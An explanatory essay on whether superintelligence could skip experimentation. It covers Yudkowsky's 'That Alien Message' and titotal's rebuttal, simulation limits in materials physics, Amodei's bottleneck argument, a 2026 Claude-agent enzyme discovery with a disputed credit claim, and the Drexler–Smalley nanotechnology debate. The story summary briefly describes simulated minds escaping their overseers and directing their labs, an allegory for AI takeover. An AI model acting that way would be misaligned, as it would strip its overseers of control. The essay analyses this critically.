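Yudkowsky made the best-known claim of this kind in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story that includes an argument. It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and Einsteins are common. One night, stars begin to change in brightness, one every second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. The changes stop after about seven weeks, by which time astronomers have recorded about four million bits. They work out that the bits form a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. Ten years later, a second picture shows that the objects have moved slightly, and physicists propose laws for the motion. The third picture forces a major correction, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

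Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that real scientists, including Einstein, use only a tiny part of the information in what they see. He claims that a superintelligence using a webcam to watch an apple fall would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, although it might still prefer Newton's theory. He reasons that a civilisation like the one in the story would think of relativity if it had ten years to study each frame.

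The claim rests on a standard account of evidence. A reasoner divides probability among many hypotheses, and each observation shifts probability from those that predicted it badly to those that predicted it well. On average, one bit of evidence can remove at most half of the remaining probability. Twenty perfectly informative bits could therefore single out one of 2²⁰, or about a million, equally likely hypotheses.

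Solomonoff induction is the ideal version of this procedure. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what is producing the data. A program *h* that is *L* bits long gets a starting weight of 2^(−*L*), which favours simple hypotheses. After some data *d*, its probability is proportional to

2^(−*L*) × P(*d* | *h*)

where P(*d* | *h*) is the probability that the program gave to the data. Nobody could run this procedure, because it needs infinite computing power, but it shows how much a reasoner could learn in theory. Suppose a program containing the laws of gravity is 8,000 bits long. About 8,000 bits of good evidence would make up for its low starting weight, and a single frame from a cheap webcam has more than seven million bits.

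But most of those bits carry no information about gravity. Yudkowsky notes that repeated information adds nothing, and that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. A computational physicist who writes as titotal based a detailed objection on this point in 2023. A superintelligence would learn a great deal from the first few frames, including that solid objects exist in three dimensions and can speed up as they fall. But once it knows that the apple falls with constant acceleration, the twenty-first frame adds almost nothing to the first twenty.

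Under Newton's theory, any two masses also attract each other, but a webcam can't detect this between apples. If two apples of 100 grams hung half a metre apart in empty space, gravity would move each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error, but this doesn't change the conclusion.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than this attraction. To measure the attraction between objects in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

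To somebody who had never heard of the Earth, the video would even be evidence against Newton's law of gravity, since the apples fall side by side without moving towards each other. That viewer might suppose that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship, or that loose objects speed up in one direction. The correct explanation requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture.

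More frames wouldn't help to choose between these explanations. If "loose objects speed up downwards" takes 200 bits to write and relativity with a hidden planet takes 1,200, the first starts ahead by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. As long as both predict the video equally well, it stays ahead by the same factor after footage of a million falling apples. For a falling apple, relativity differs from Newton's theory by only about one part in a billion. Astronomers told the two theories apart using Mercury's orbit, which turns about a hundredth of a degree per century faster than Newton's theory predicts, and starlight, which bent by about a two-thousandth of a degree as it passed the Sun during an eclipse.

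Defenders of Yudkowsky's claim have suggested that a superintelligence could also use other details in a real video, such as colour fringes from the lens. titotal answers that it might learn from the fringes that light of different colours bends differently, but would then need other facts it doesn't have, such as the temperature of the light source. titotal also asks readers to work out how a superintelligence could get relativity from a picture of an apple and a picture of grass, then reveals that both pictures came from computer animations whose code contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

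Yudkowsky claimed only that relativity would be under consideration, which is harder to refute than the claim titotal attacks. A mind that listed every short theory would include relativity before seeing any apple. One fact in the video even points towards it, because Einstein's theory starts from the observation that objects fall at the same rate whatever their weight. titotal replies that a monkey at a typewriter could also write down the right equations. To build anything with a theory, a superintelligence would need good reason to believe it over its rivals, and three frames of video can't provide that.

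The story's ending supports a more modest claim than its moral does. The humans discover that they are living in a simulation run by slow, rather dim aliens, and they eventually break out. To do so, they read the aliens' physics papers, learn more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens had, and send orders to the aliens' laboratories. Although they think far better than the aliens, they still rely on experiments the aliens ran.

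### Calculating instead of measuring

An AI system that can read can learn relativity from textbooks, so it doesn't need to work it out from watching apples fall. Physicists also know the laws that govern ordinary materials, so a superintelligence might try to replace laboratory work with simulation.

The band gap is a good test of that hope. It is a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, and it determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can use. In principle, we can calculate it by solving the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, for all the electrons in the material. But every electron repels every other, so the equation has to describe them all together. Suppose we divide space coarsely, into ten points in each direction, giving 1,000 positions. Describing one electron takes 1,000 numbers, and describing two takes a million,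 one for each pair of positions. Describing *N* electrons takes 10^(3*N*). One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons, so just writing down the description would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Physicists therefore use approximations. The most popular is density functional theory, which keeps track only of how densely the electrons fill each part of space. That takes 1,000 numbers on the same coarse grid, however many electrons there are. The theory would be exact if physicists knew one term, which covers the complicated ways electrons avoid each other. Nobody knows a usable exact form of that term, so physicists approximate it. The simplest approximation treats the electrons around each point as if they were spread evenly, and often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two or more.

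A more accurate method called GW takes far more computing time, because the work grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons instead of the third. If the simple method takes a supercomputer one minute for 100 electrons and GW takes 100 minutes, then for 1,000 electrons the simple method would take about 17 hours and GW nearly two years. For 10,000 electrons, GW would take about 19,000 years. Even a very thorough version of GW gave band gaps that differed from the measured values by 11 per cent for zinc oxide and 8 per cent for diamond, although diamond is about as simple as a crystal can be.

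Physicists know that the calculation is less accurate for zinc oxide than for most materials because they measured the real material. They couldn't have learned this from the output alone. For a material that nobody has made, they can only guess the size of the error, based on how accurate the calculation was for similar materials. The calculation also assumes a perfect crystal, but a real block of silicon has impurities, and somebody has to examine the block to identify them.

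Simulation is still very useful for deciding what to test. A company looking for a new material might have a thousand candidates. It could discard nine-tenths of them with a quick, rough calculation, discard most of the rest with a slower one, and make only the last few in the laboratory. The rough calculation can be wrong about some materials, as long as it doesn't rule out too many good ones.

Machine learning has recently made such calculations much faster. A neural network trained on examples of density functional calculations can give similar answers in a tiny fraction of the time. In 2025 Meta and its academic partners released more than 100 million of these calculations on molecules for training such networks. A network trained this way also reproduces the errors of the original method, so the gain is mainly speed. Skala, a network that Microsoft researchers presented the same year,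 was designed for accuracy instead. It supplies the unknown term in density functional theory and was trained on much more accurate calculations on small molecules. On similar molecules, its typical errors are small enough for a lot of practical chemistry. It may not be as accurate on a crystal like zinc oxide, so physicists would have to check its results there.

Other models learn directly from measurements. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) attributes the strength of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, to a specialised dataset that took decades to collect. AlphaFold can spare a biologist months of work on a new protein because many biologists had already done that work on other proteins.

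### What hardness results leave open

People who expect more from simulation reply that results about computational difficulty usually concern exact answers in the worst case. A salesman who has to visit 20 cities can choose among about 60 million billion round trips. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the shortest trip through many cities, and most computer scientists think there isn't one. But for ordinary distances on a map, a fast method can guarantee a trip at most 50 per cent longer than the shortest, and it usually does much better.

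Protein folding is a similar case. Computer scientists have proved that simplified versions of the problem are hard in the worst case, yet AlphaFold predicts the shapes of many natural proteins well. Natural proteins are easier than the worst case because evolution favoured ones that fold reliably. An engineer could likewise use only materials whose behaviour is easy to calculate.

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram gives a more general reason to expect shortcuts. He thinks many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find out what they will do without working through every step. But he argues that every such system also has infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", features simple enough to predict directly. For example, an astronomer can predict where the Moon will be next year without tracking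 its atoms. Wolfram thinks brains get by in the world by using these pockets, so a better mind might find ones that humans have missed.

Chemists already use shortcuts to predict a good deal about salt, so the 10⁸⁴ numbers don't prove that a superintelligence couldn't predict how it behaves. But the existence of some shortcuts doesn't mean there is one for the particular quantity an engineer needs. Engineers also have to check a new shortcut against measurements before they can safely rely on it, so finding one usually takes at least some experiments.

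### Amodei's limits on what intelligence can achieve

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers these limits more broadly in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and runs in millions of copies. He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. He compares intelligence to pilots in an air force, where hiring more pilots doesn't help once there are no planes left for them to fly.

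Some of the limits Amodei describes come from the speed of the outside world. Cells grow at their own pace, animal experiments can take months, and scientists often need the result of one experiment to plan the next. Data can also be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better without a bigger accelerator. Some systems, including chaotic ones, are too complex to predict much further ahead than we can now. People also set limits through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. Other limits come from the laws of physics, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

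Amodei thinks only the laws of physics would stay completely fixed. Most of these limits would loosen over time, in his view, because researchers could use intelligence to find ways around them. They might, for example, develop a laboratory test that replaces experiments on live animals, or a better way to run clinical trials.

He is especially hopeful about biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. He thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many also seem to have been possible earlier. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a natural defence system in bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to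 edit genes.

These figures are Amodei's own judgements, and the evidence for them is mixed. Scientists who have made one big discovery also get more money, better students and better equipment, so repeated success doesn't prove that talent was the main cause. Some of the 25 years also went into necessary work. In 2007, biologists first showed by experiment that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses, and it would have been hard to turn the system into a tool without knowing what it did. A cleverer biologist might have run that experiment years earlier but would still have needed to run it.

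### Fewer and faster experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the need for experiments to slow a superintelligence much less than it slows human scientists. They argue that a superintelligence would need fewer tests and would design faster ones.

Better thinking can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a hospital has 1,024 blood samples and knows that exactly one is infected. Testing them one at a time would take about 512 tests on average. But a technician could number the samples from 0 to 1,023 and write each number as ten binary digits. The first test would use a mixture of all the samples whose first digit is 1, the second a mixture of those whose second digit is 1, and so on. The ten results give the binary digits of the infected sample's number. The tests don't depend on one another, so the technician can run them at the same time. The chemistry is no faster than before, but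 each test provides a full bit of information, the most that a yes-or-no answer can give.

The trick works only if the test can still detect the infection when it is diluted among 512 samples, and somebody has to measure whether it can. Shortcuts in medicine can fail in the same way. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. Doctors could check a patient's heartbeat in minutes instead of waiting years to see who survived. In 1989 a large trial reported that patients on two of these drugs had died more often than patients on a placebo. A superintelligence might have suspected the danger sooner, but it could hardly have been sure from the heartbeats alone.

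A simple calculation shows how much depends on cutting the time for experiments. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 60 days of thinking and 40 of experiments. If thinking becomes *a* times faster and experiments take *b* times less time, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.6/*a* + 0.4/*b*)

If a project takes 100 days, 60 for thinking and 40 for experiments, making the thinking 10,000 times faster cuts it to about nine minutes. The experiments still take 40 days, so the whole project is only 2.5 times faster. Thinking only ten times faster would already have made the project 2.2 times faster, so the next thousandfold increase adds very little. Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law.

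If better thinking also removes nine-tenths of the experimental time, the project takes just over four days, a speed-up of about 25-fold. If it removes 99 per cent, the speed-up is nearly 250-fold. Once thinking is fast, nearly all further gain comes from needing less laboratory time. This is why Amodei and Yudkowsky can agree that experiments are a bottleneck and still expect very different things from superintelligence.

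The 60-40 split is invented, and real projects vary a lot. In a drug trial where 95 per cent of the time is spent waiting for patients to get better or worse, even instant thinking would speed up the trial by only about 5 per cent. The formula also holds only if thinking and experiments take turns. Where scientists already think while their experiments run, faster thinking saves less time.

### The enzyme system of September 2026

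An example is a discovery about reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, which Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026. Biologists use these enzymes in many laboratory techniques. Databases now hold billions of protein sequences, far more than anyone can read. Ordinary software searches them for features that a researcher has chosen in advance, so it misses unexpected ones.

In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (2026), Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues used agents based on Anthropic's model Claude to search 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* (2026), 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases and picked out 20 for a closer look. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need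 weeks or months to do this. The agents worked about 20,000 hours in total, which is ten years of full-time work for one person, so they finished sooner because there were many of them rather than because each was especially efficient.

One agent noticed a strange pattern in viruses that infect bacteria. The gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase was next to a gene for an unknown protein and a row of repeated stretches of DNA, each about 200 letters long. CRISPR also has a row of repeats, which is how biologists first noticed it. Biologists already knew of the reverse transcriptase, as NDTV's *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026) points out, so the claim of novelty is about the wider system, which Anthropic calls ART.

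Human scientists then did all the laboratory work. Yoon and colleagues report that the repeats are very active when one of these viruses infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, and that they appear as separate units. This suggests that a set of different RNAs might direct the enzyme, and Anthropic thinks ART might be programmable, like CRISPR. But nobody yet knows what ART does. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results are interesting but don't demonstrate gene editing. As of early October, the paper had not been peer reviewed.

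Credit for the discovery is in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished research describes essentially the same finding. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said his team had been sharing its research with Claude. He told CNN that he had put drafts of his dissertation, among other material, into his private account. Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work, and accepts that he can't prove it did. He thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

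According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude had "only high-level direction" from the company's scientists. Yoon and colleagues add that the agents' records show that Claude spotted the repeats by looking directly at the DNA. If so, it didn't just recite a result it had read, but its training may still have made it more likely to look there or to find the pattern interesting. The people who set up the search were also unusually well qualified. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin notes that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that Yoon had worked in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR.

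The idea was probably within human reach, whoever deserves the credit for it. Mestre says he had already found it, and Amodei says a team at Stanford independently described a similar but distinct system. The search is better evidence that existing data can contain discoveries people haven't had time to look for. A superintelligence might find many of these before running any new experiments.

Finding out what ART does will be slower. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London says most of the work in science is turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. Anthropic is investing in ways for its agents to operate laboratory equipment safely, which could shorten that work as well. But Yuval Elani of Imperial College London thinks robots are still a long way from doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

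## Molecular nanotechnology: what the designs claim and what critics answer

Molecular nanotechnology, or manufacturing by molecular machines, has been described in detail, but no one can build it yet. In a 1959 lecture, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, the physicist Richard Feynman suggested arranging individual atoms. The engineer Eric Drexler worked out how machines might do it in a popular book, *Engines of Creation* (1986), and a technical one, *Nanosystems* (1992). The technology is a test of whether a superintelligence could build what humans can imagine but cannot make. It is not evidence that some ideas are beyond humans, since humans thought of it.

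Feynman estimated that all the books in the world would fit into a cube about an eighth of a millimetre wide if each bit of information took 100 atoms. He knew that this was possible because DNA already stores a bit in about 50 atoms. Yudkowsky and Soares retell the calculation in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By their figures, a modern memory card holds about 6,000 times less in the same volume. Engineers have increased storage density enormously in the more than sixty years since Feynman's estimate, but no product on sale matches it.

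In *Molecular engineering*, Drexler (1981) proposed that chemists who learned to design proteins could use them to build molecular machinery, which would then place reactive chemical groups with atomic precision. He developed the idea in his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), which became the basis of *Nanosystems*.

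### The argument from living cells

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that molecular factories already exist. Algae about a thousandth of a millimetre wide run on sunlight and can copy themselves in less than a day. Every cell also contains ribosomes, molecular machines that read genetic instructions and assemble the specified proteins from amino acids. These examples show that the laws of physics allow tiny machines that follow instructions and make more of themselves.

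They then argue that biology falls far short of what is possible, because evolution can reach only some designs. A mutation spreads when it helps the animal that has it, so each step towards a complicated structure normally has to be useful by itself. In giraffes, for example, a nerve from the brain to the throat runs down the neck, loops around a large artery near the heart and runs back up. The detour is about four and a half metres long. The same nerve took a direct route in the giraffe's fishlike ancestors. An engineer would reroute it, but evolution would need several changes at once, each useless alone.

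Such combinations hardly ever occur by chance. If a structure needs five gene variants and each occurs in one animal in ten, only one animal in 100,000 has all five. Even if the combination is very helpful, that animal's offspring usually won't inherit it. This may be why biologists know of only three cases in which evolution produced a freely rotating wheel, all of them molecular, since a wheel and its bearing are useless without each other.

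These examples are good evidence that evolution misses some designs, but they don't show that any particular better design exists. The giraffe is also a rather favourable example for Yudkowsky and Soares. Bacteria have evolved for billions of years in vast populations, so evolution has explored their chemistry far more thoroughly than ways to wire a long neck. Critics of nanotechnology think that some of life's basic chemical pathways are already about as good as they can be.

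Yudkowsky and Soares's second argument is about materials. Strong covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, link the amino acids of a protein into a chain. But the chain must fold to work, and mostly weak forces hold the folds in place. Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes about half an attojoule (an attojoule is a billionth of a billionth of a joule), which is more than a hundred times the typical energy of thermal motion at room temperature. The forces between the folds are at least ten times weaker than that bond, and often hundreds of times weaker, so heat alone can break a single contact.

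Weak forces may have helped proteins evolve. A mutation can slightly alter a protein's fold and leave it working, whereas a change to a rigid structure would more often ruin it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a designer who can plan ahead could use much stronger materials, and that machines made from them could do things proteins can't.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an artificial red blood cell that Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, designed on paper in 1998. It is a hollow diamond or corundum sphere, a thousandth of a millimetre wide, that holds gas at 1,000 atmospheres. Freitas calculated that the sphere could withstand a hundred times that pressure, and that these spheres would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as an equal volume of natural cells. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this exact design might well fail, but use it to estimate how far engineered devices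 could outperform biology. It is reasonable evidence for that, provided somebody can make a nearly flawless sphere.

### What *Nanosystems* calculates

In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random until some react. In mechanosynthesis, a machine would hold a reactive molecule and bring it to one chosen site, so that it could react only there. *Nanosystems* covers the physics of this process, the parts of the machinery and possible ways to develop it. Most of the book's designs use diamondoid materials, which are stiff and, like diamond, have a dense network of strong bonds.

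Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, includes one of Drexler's proposed reactions, for adding a carbon atom to a workpiece. A tool holds the atom by a double bond, which consists of two different kinds of bond. The tool brings the atom to a strained part of the workpiece, where the atom bonds easily. The tool then twists 90 degrees to break one of its two bonds with the atom and pulls away to break the other, leaving the atom on the workpiece.

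Heat makes everything at this scale shake, so the tool might miss its target. Its typical displacement is approximately

Δ*x* = √(*kT*/*k*ₛ)

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature and *k*ₛ is the stiffness, the force needed to push the part aside divided by the distance it moves. Freitas uses the same relation in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, *kT* is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If the stiffness is 10 newtons per metre, which scanning probe microscopes can already achieve, dividing gives 4.1 × 10⁻²² square metres. The square root is 2 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, or 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart, so the tool shakes by less than a seventh of that distance.

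How precisely the arm can place atoms depends heavily on its material. A square diamond arm 100 nanometres long and 20 thick has a bending stiffness of about 40 newtons per metre, and its end would shake by 0.01 nanometres. Protein is a few hundred times less stiff, so the end of a protein arm of the same size would shake by about 0.2 nanometres, which is more than the distance between the atoms it is meant to place.

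The chance of a large error falls very quickly as stiffness rises. Suppose a step fails whenever the tool is more than 0.1 nanometres off to either side. A tool with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre would fail about once in a million tries, one a quarter as stiff about once in 70, and one twice as stiff about once in 270 billion.

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, give Drexler's estimate of how accurate the machinery would have to be. His simplest diamondoid assembler, a machine that could build by mechanosynthesis, has about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, and could tolerate one error in 100 million operations. If each operation places one atom, a machine that accurate would build a perfect copy about 82 per cent of the time. At one error in a million, an average copy would contain 20 mistakes.

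For larger products, Drexler would also include spare parts, so that the product works even if some of its parts are defective. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so even at one error in 10¹⁵, the rate he expected from mature systems, some 50 billion atoms would be misplaced.

Friction is the next problem, because molecular bearings would have no room for oil. Drexler's solution is to mismatch the atoms on the two sliding surfaces. If an inner ring with 10 evenly spaced bumps turns inside an outer ring with 10 hollows, all the bumps catch at once and the ring jerks from one position to the next. If the outer ring has 11 hollows, the bumps catch at different times and most of the forces cancel out, leaving 110 tiny obstacles per turn instead of 10 large ones.

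*Nanosystems* also describes devices that could carry out more than a million operations per second and factories that could produce a one-kilogram object in under three hours, according to a review by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. A single device placing a million atoms per second would need more than a trillion years to build a kilogram of diamond. Doing it in an hour would take about 14 million billion devices, so Drexler's factories would have to build more factories. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle report that his one-kilogram desktop factory, which assembles larger and larger parts in ten stages, could copy itself in about an hour if it could make all of its own components.

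Drexler usually chose designs that were easy to analyse over designs that would perform best. For example, his computers use sliding rods because in 1992 their behaviour was easier to calculate than that of tiny electronic circuits. He calls this approach exploratory engineering. In a passage that Robin Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler*, Drexler compares it to the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed that rockets could reach space long before anyone built one that did. The methods are similar, but people remember Tsiolkovsky because he was right, so his example doesn't show that Drexler's designs would work.

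### Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow molecules of carbon. He credited *Engines of Creation* with starting his interest in nanotechnology, but came to think that Drexler's assemblers were impossible. *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, his 2001 article in Scientific American, explains why and gives "never" as the answer to how soon we will see such machines.

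Smalley's first objection was that an assembler would have fat fingers. In a chemical reaction, every atom near the site affects the others, so he thought the machine would need a separate arm to control each one. Because the arms would also be made of atoms, they wouldn't all fit. His second objection was that the fingers would be sticky. An atom that bonded to a finger might not come off at the right place. He called both problems fundamental.

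Drexler and seven colleagues replied later that year that many reactions need only two molecules, and that the machine can fix one to a surface and hold the other with a single tool. The rest of the atoms don't need fingers because their neighbours already hold them. They agreed that some molecules would stick to the tool, but said a designer could choose reactions in which the tool lets go, as in the twist-and-pull example. They also pointed out that ribosomes, which position and join molecules precisely, would have the same two problems if those problems were fundamental.

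This seems to me a successful answer to the claim of impossibility.

 It leaves open how many reactions a single tool could carry out reliably, and the later exchange never settled that.

In December 2003 Chemical & Engineering News printed four letters between Drexler and Smalley, introduced by Baum. Drexler complained that Smalley had attacked a machine nobody had proposed. He wrote that his assemblers, like ribosomes and enzymes (proteins that speed up particular reactions), neither had nor needed the fingers Smalley had described. Smalley took this to mean that the assemblers would use enzymes, and asked where the enzymes would come from and how the machine would replace damaged ones. He added that enzymes work only in water, so an assembler that relied on them could never make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon.

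Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Computer-controlled conveyors and positioning devices would do the work that water and random motion do in a cell. He described most of the remaining difficulties as systems engineering and referred Smalley to *Nanosystems* for the details.

Smalley accused Drexler of no longer talking about real chemistry. He wrote that two molecules don't react as desired just because a robot arm pushes them together. The atoms have to move along a particular path, and he thought only something like an enzyme could guide them. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

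Smalley and Drexler were partly arguing about different machines. Smalley attacked the idea of tiny, free-floating, self-copying robots like those in *Engines of Creation*, while Drexler defended a desktop factory. Drexler also cited enzymes as proof that precise chemistry doesn't need fingers, but Smalley saw enzymes as the only known way to do precise chemistry.

Smalley's claim about water was too strong, since chemists have shown that some enzymes work in other liquids. But he asked a good question about the length of the list. Drexler said the machinery would be reliable "for suitably chosen reactants", and a designer can avoid reactions that go wrong. But a factory still needs enough good reactions to make all its own parts, and neither man showed in the letters whether enough exist. Stiffness doesn't help here, because a tool in exactly the right place can still set off the wrong reaction.

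### The National Research Council's verdict

In 2006 a committee of American scientists and engineers published an assessment requested by Congress, the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size*. The committee had to judge whether molecular self-assembly, in which parts come together by themselves, was feasible for manufacturing. After a workshop with outside experts, it split the task in two and considered Drexler's kind of chemistry separately.

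Open Philanthropy notes that the committee identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations, but the committee did not accept them as a reliable guide to what future factories could do. It concluded that such systems' range of possible reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It also found his work hard to evaluate, because scientists normally study what exists and engineers normally design what they can build fairly soon.

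The committee recommended experiments, including demonstrations that would supply "ground truth for abstract models", as quoted in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded. Both sides could claim some support from the report, since it gave no reason to think the machines impossible but also no grounds for treating the figures in *Nanosystems* as established.

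Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive and said it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy points out that the Royal Society cited very little work on the question and seems to have had the earlier floating assemblers in mind. Open Philanthropy said in its own review that it knew of no generally accepted proof that such machines are possible or impossible.

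### Surfaces that rearrange themselves

Later critics have concentrated on particular parts of the designs, including their surfaces. Each carbon atom inside a diamond bonds to four neighbours, but an atom at a freshly cut surface has fewer, and its unused bonds are very reactive. The surface atom may bond to the atom next to it, which changes the shape of the surface, or to a stray molecule. This matters little for a diamond in a ring, where only a tiny fraction of the atoms are at the surface, but in a diamond cube two nanometres wide, roughly a quarter are.

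Drexler's designs deal with this by capping the unused bonds with hydrogen. A commenter on the physicist Richard Jones's blog post *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* thinks diamond was a very good choice, because it is one of the few materials whose surface keeps its regular pattern when capped this way. But the commenter complains that *Nanosystems* gives too little detail on how to build even with diamond. A tool has to remove some of the hydrogen before it can add an atom, and the workpiece must keep its shape at every stage while part of it is bare.

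Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, calls Drexler's goal "matter compilation" in *Nanotechnology*, his contribution to a published debate. He expects the method to work with only a limited range of materials. He may not disagree much with Drexler, who discusses only a limited range himself and wrote in *Engines of Creation* that assemblers would not be able to build everything that could exist. But having few materials makes it harder to build a complete factory, which needs motors, sensors and wiring as well as stiff arms.

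### Friction between molecular parts

Jones has warned that strong forces between surfaces could make tiny moving parts stick and seize up. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle answer that designers have known about sticking since 1959, when Feynman suggested running small bearings dry, and that Drexler analysed how to avoid it in 1987. Drexler's badly matched rings are meant to prevent it.

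The harder question is how much energy the moving parts would lose. Researchers have since measured friction in nested carbon nanotubes, which are tubes of carbon atoms that slide inside one another. These are about the closest anyone has come to Drexler's ideal bearing. Critics say the friction is orders of magnitude higher than his figures, perhaps because the ends of the tubes catch.

Defenders can reply that the machines could run more slowly. If drag is proportional to speed, a bearing that turns at a tenth of the speed wastes a hundredth of the power. It also does only a tenth as much work in a given time, so the factory would need ten times as many bearings to produce as much. The reply is a good defence of the claim that molecular machines could work, but it does little to show that they would be extraordinarily productive, because a larger, slower factory might lose much of its advantage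 over ordinary ones.

### Power and raw materials

A working assembler also needs energy and raw materials. Its interior has to be empty except for the molecules it is working on, because a stray water molecule could react with a tool. Critics argue that the machinery for bringing in materials would inevitably leak, and that pumping out whatever leaked in would take too much energy. They add that without liquid inside, loose parts would clump together.

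In Drexler's design, wheels with pockets would bring in the raw materials. Each pocket would fit one kind of molecule, pick it up outside, carry it through the wall and release it inside. A pocket would occasionally pick up the wrong molecule, but several wheels in a row could correct this. If each wheel let through one wrong molecule in 1,000, and the errors were independent, five wheels would let through only one in 10¹⁵. Loose parts would not clump together, because a machine would hold each part until it had attached it to something else.

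Power and raw materials are easier to supply to a factory than to a free-living machine. A desktop factory can plug into the electricity supply and use deliveries of purified chemicals. A machine that lived outdoors would have to collect sunlight, gather carbon from air that is only about 0.04 per cent carbon dioxide, and find any other elements it needed while wind and rain carried it around. Algae do this with a great deal of machinery, all of which a diamondoid version would have to replace.

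Drexler's more recent work concerns factories. In the 2003 letters, he said they would contain no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots", and *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* (Drexler 2013) again describes factory-style systems. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, write that machines like those in *Nanosystems* could copy themselves using sunlight and air. Open Philanthropy reports that Drexler considers his analysis of free-floating assemblers less certain than that of factories, so even a convincing case for factories would leave much of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim unproven.

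### Whether biology lacks strength

The argument about weak forces in proteins has also drawn the objection that biology uses strong bonds. Sulphur atoms link the protein chains in hair and fingernails, a dense network of covalent bonds stiffens wood, and bone contains a hard mineral. Yudkowsky and Soares mention all of these, but answer that a material breaks at its weakest points, so a few strong bonds don't make it strong. This seems right for flesh, though they accept that bone and wood are weaker than diamond mostly because their bonds are sparser or less regular.

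Resistance to cracking matters as well as strength, and diamond cracks easily even though it is very hard. On the usual scale of crack resistance, an ordinary diamond crystal scores about 2 and bone about 2 to 4. Engineers have made diamond composites that score more than 26, so a designer could probably get both strength and crack resistance, but only with a more complicated structure than a plain crystal. The gain over bone would be far smaller than the hundredfold difference between the strongest and weakest forces in a protein.

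Chemists raise a more basic objection. Enzymes need to be flexible, because many change shape to grip a molecule, help it react and release the product. If weak forces make this possible, replacing them with strong bonds could stop the machinery from working. Critics conclude that any machine able to do varied chemistry would need floppy parts, which would shake too much to position anything accurately.

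The twist-and-pull tool is a possible counterexample, since a motor moves it and it doesn't have to change shape. Supporters think such tools could replace enzymes for the reactions that matter. Sceptics reply that a rigid tool can't detect whether the reaction has happened, while an enzyme's change of shape depends on whether it has. Drexler's designs include mechanical sensors that could test the workpiece after a step, but these would take up space and slow the process. The dispute depends on Smalley's question of how many reactions can work without an enzyme.

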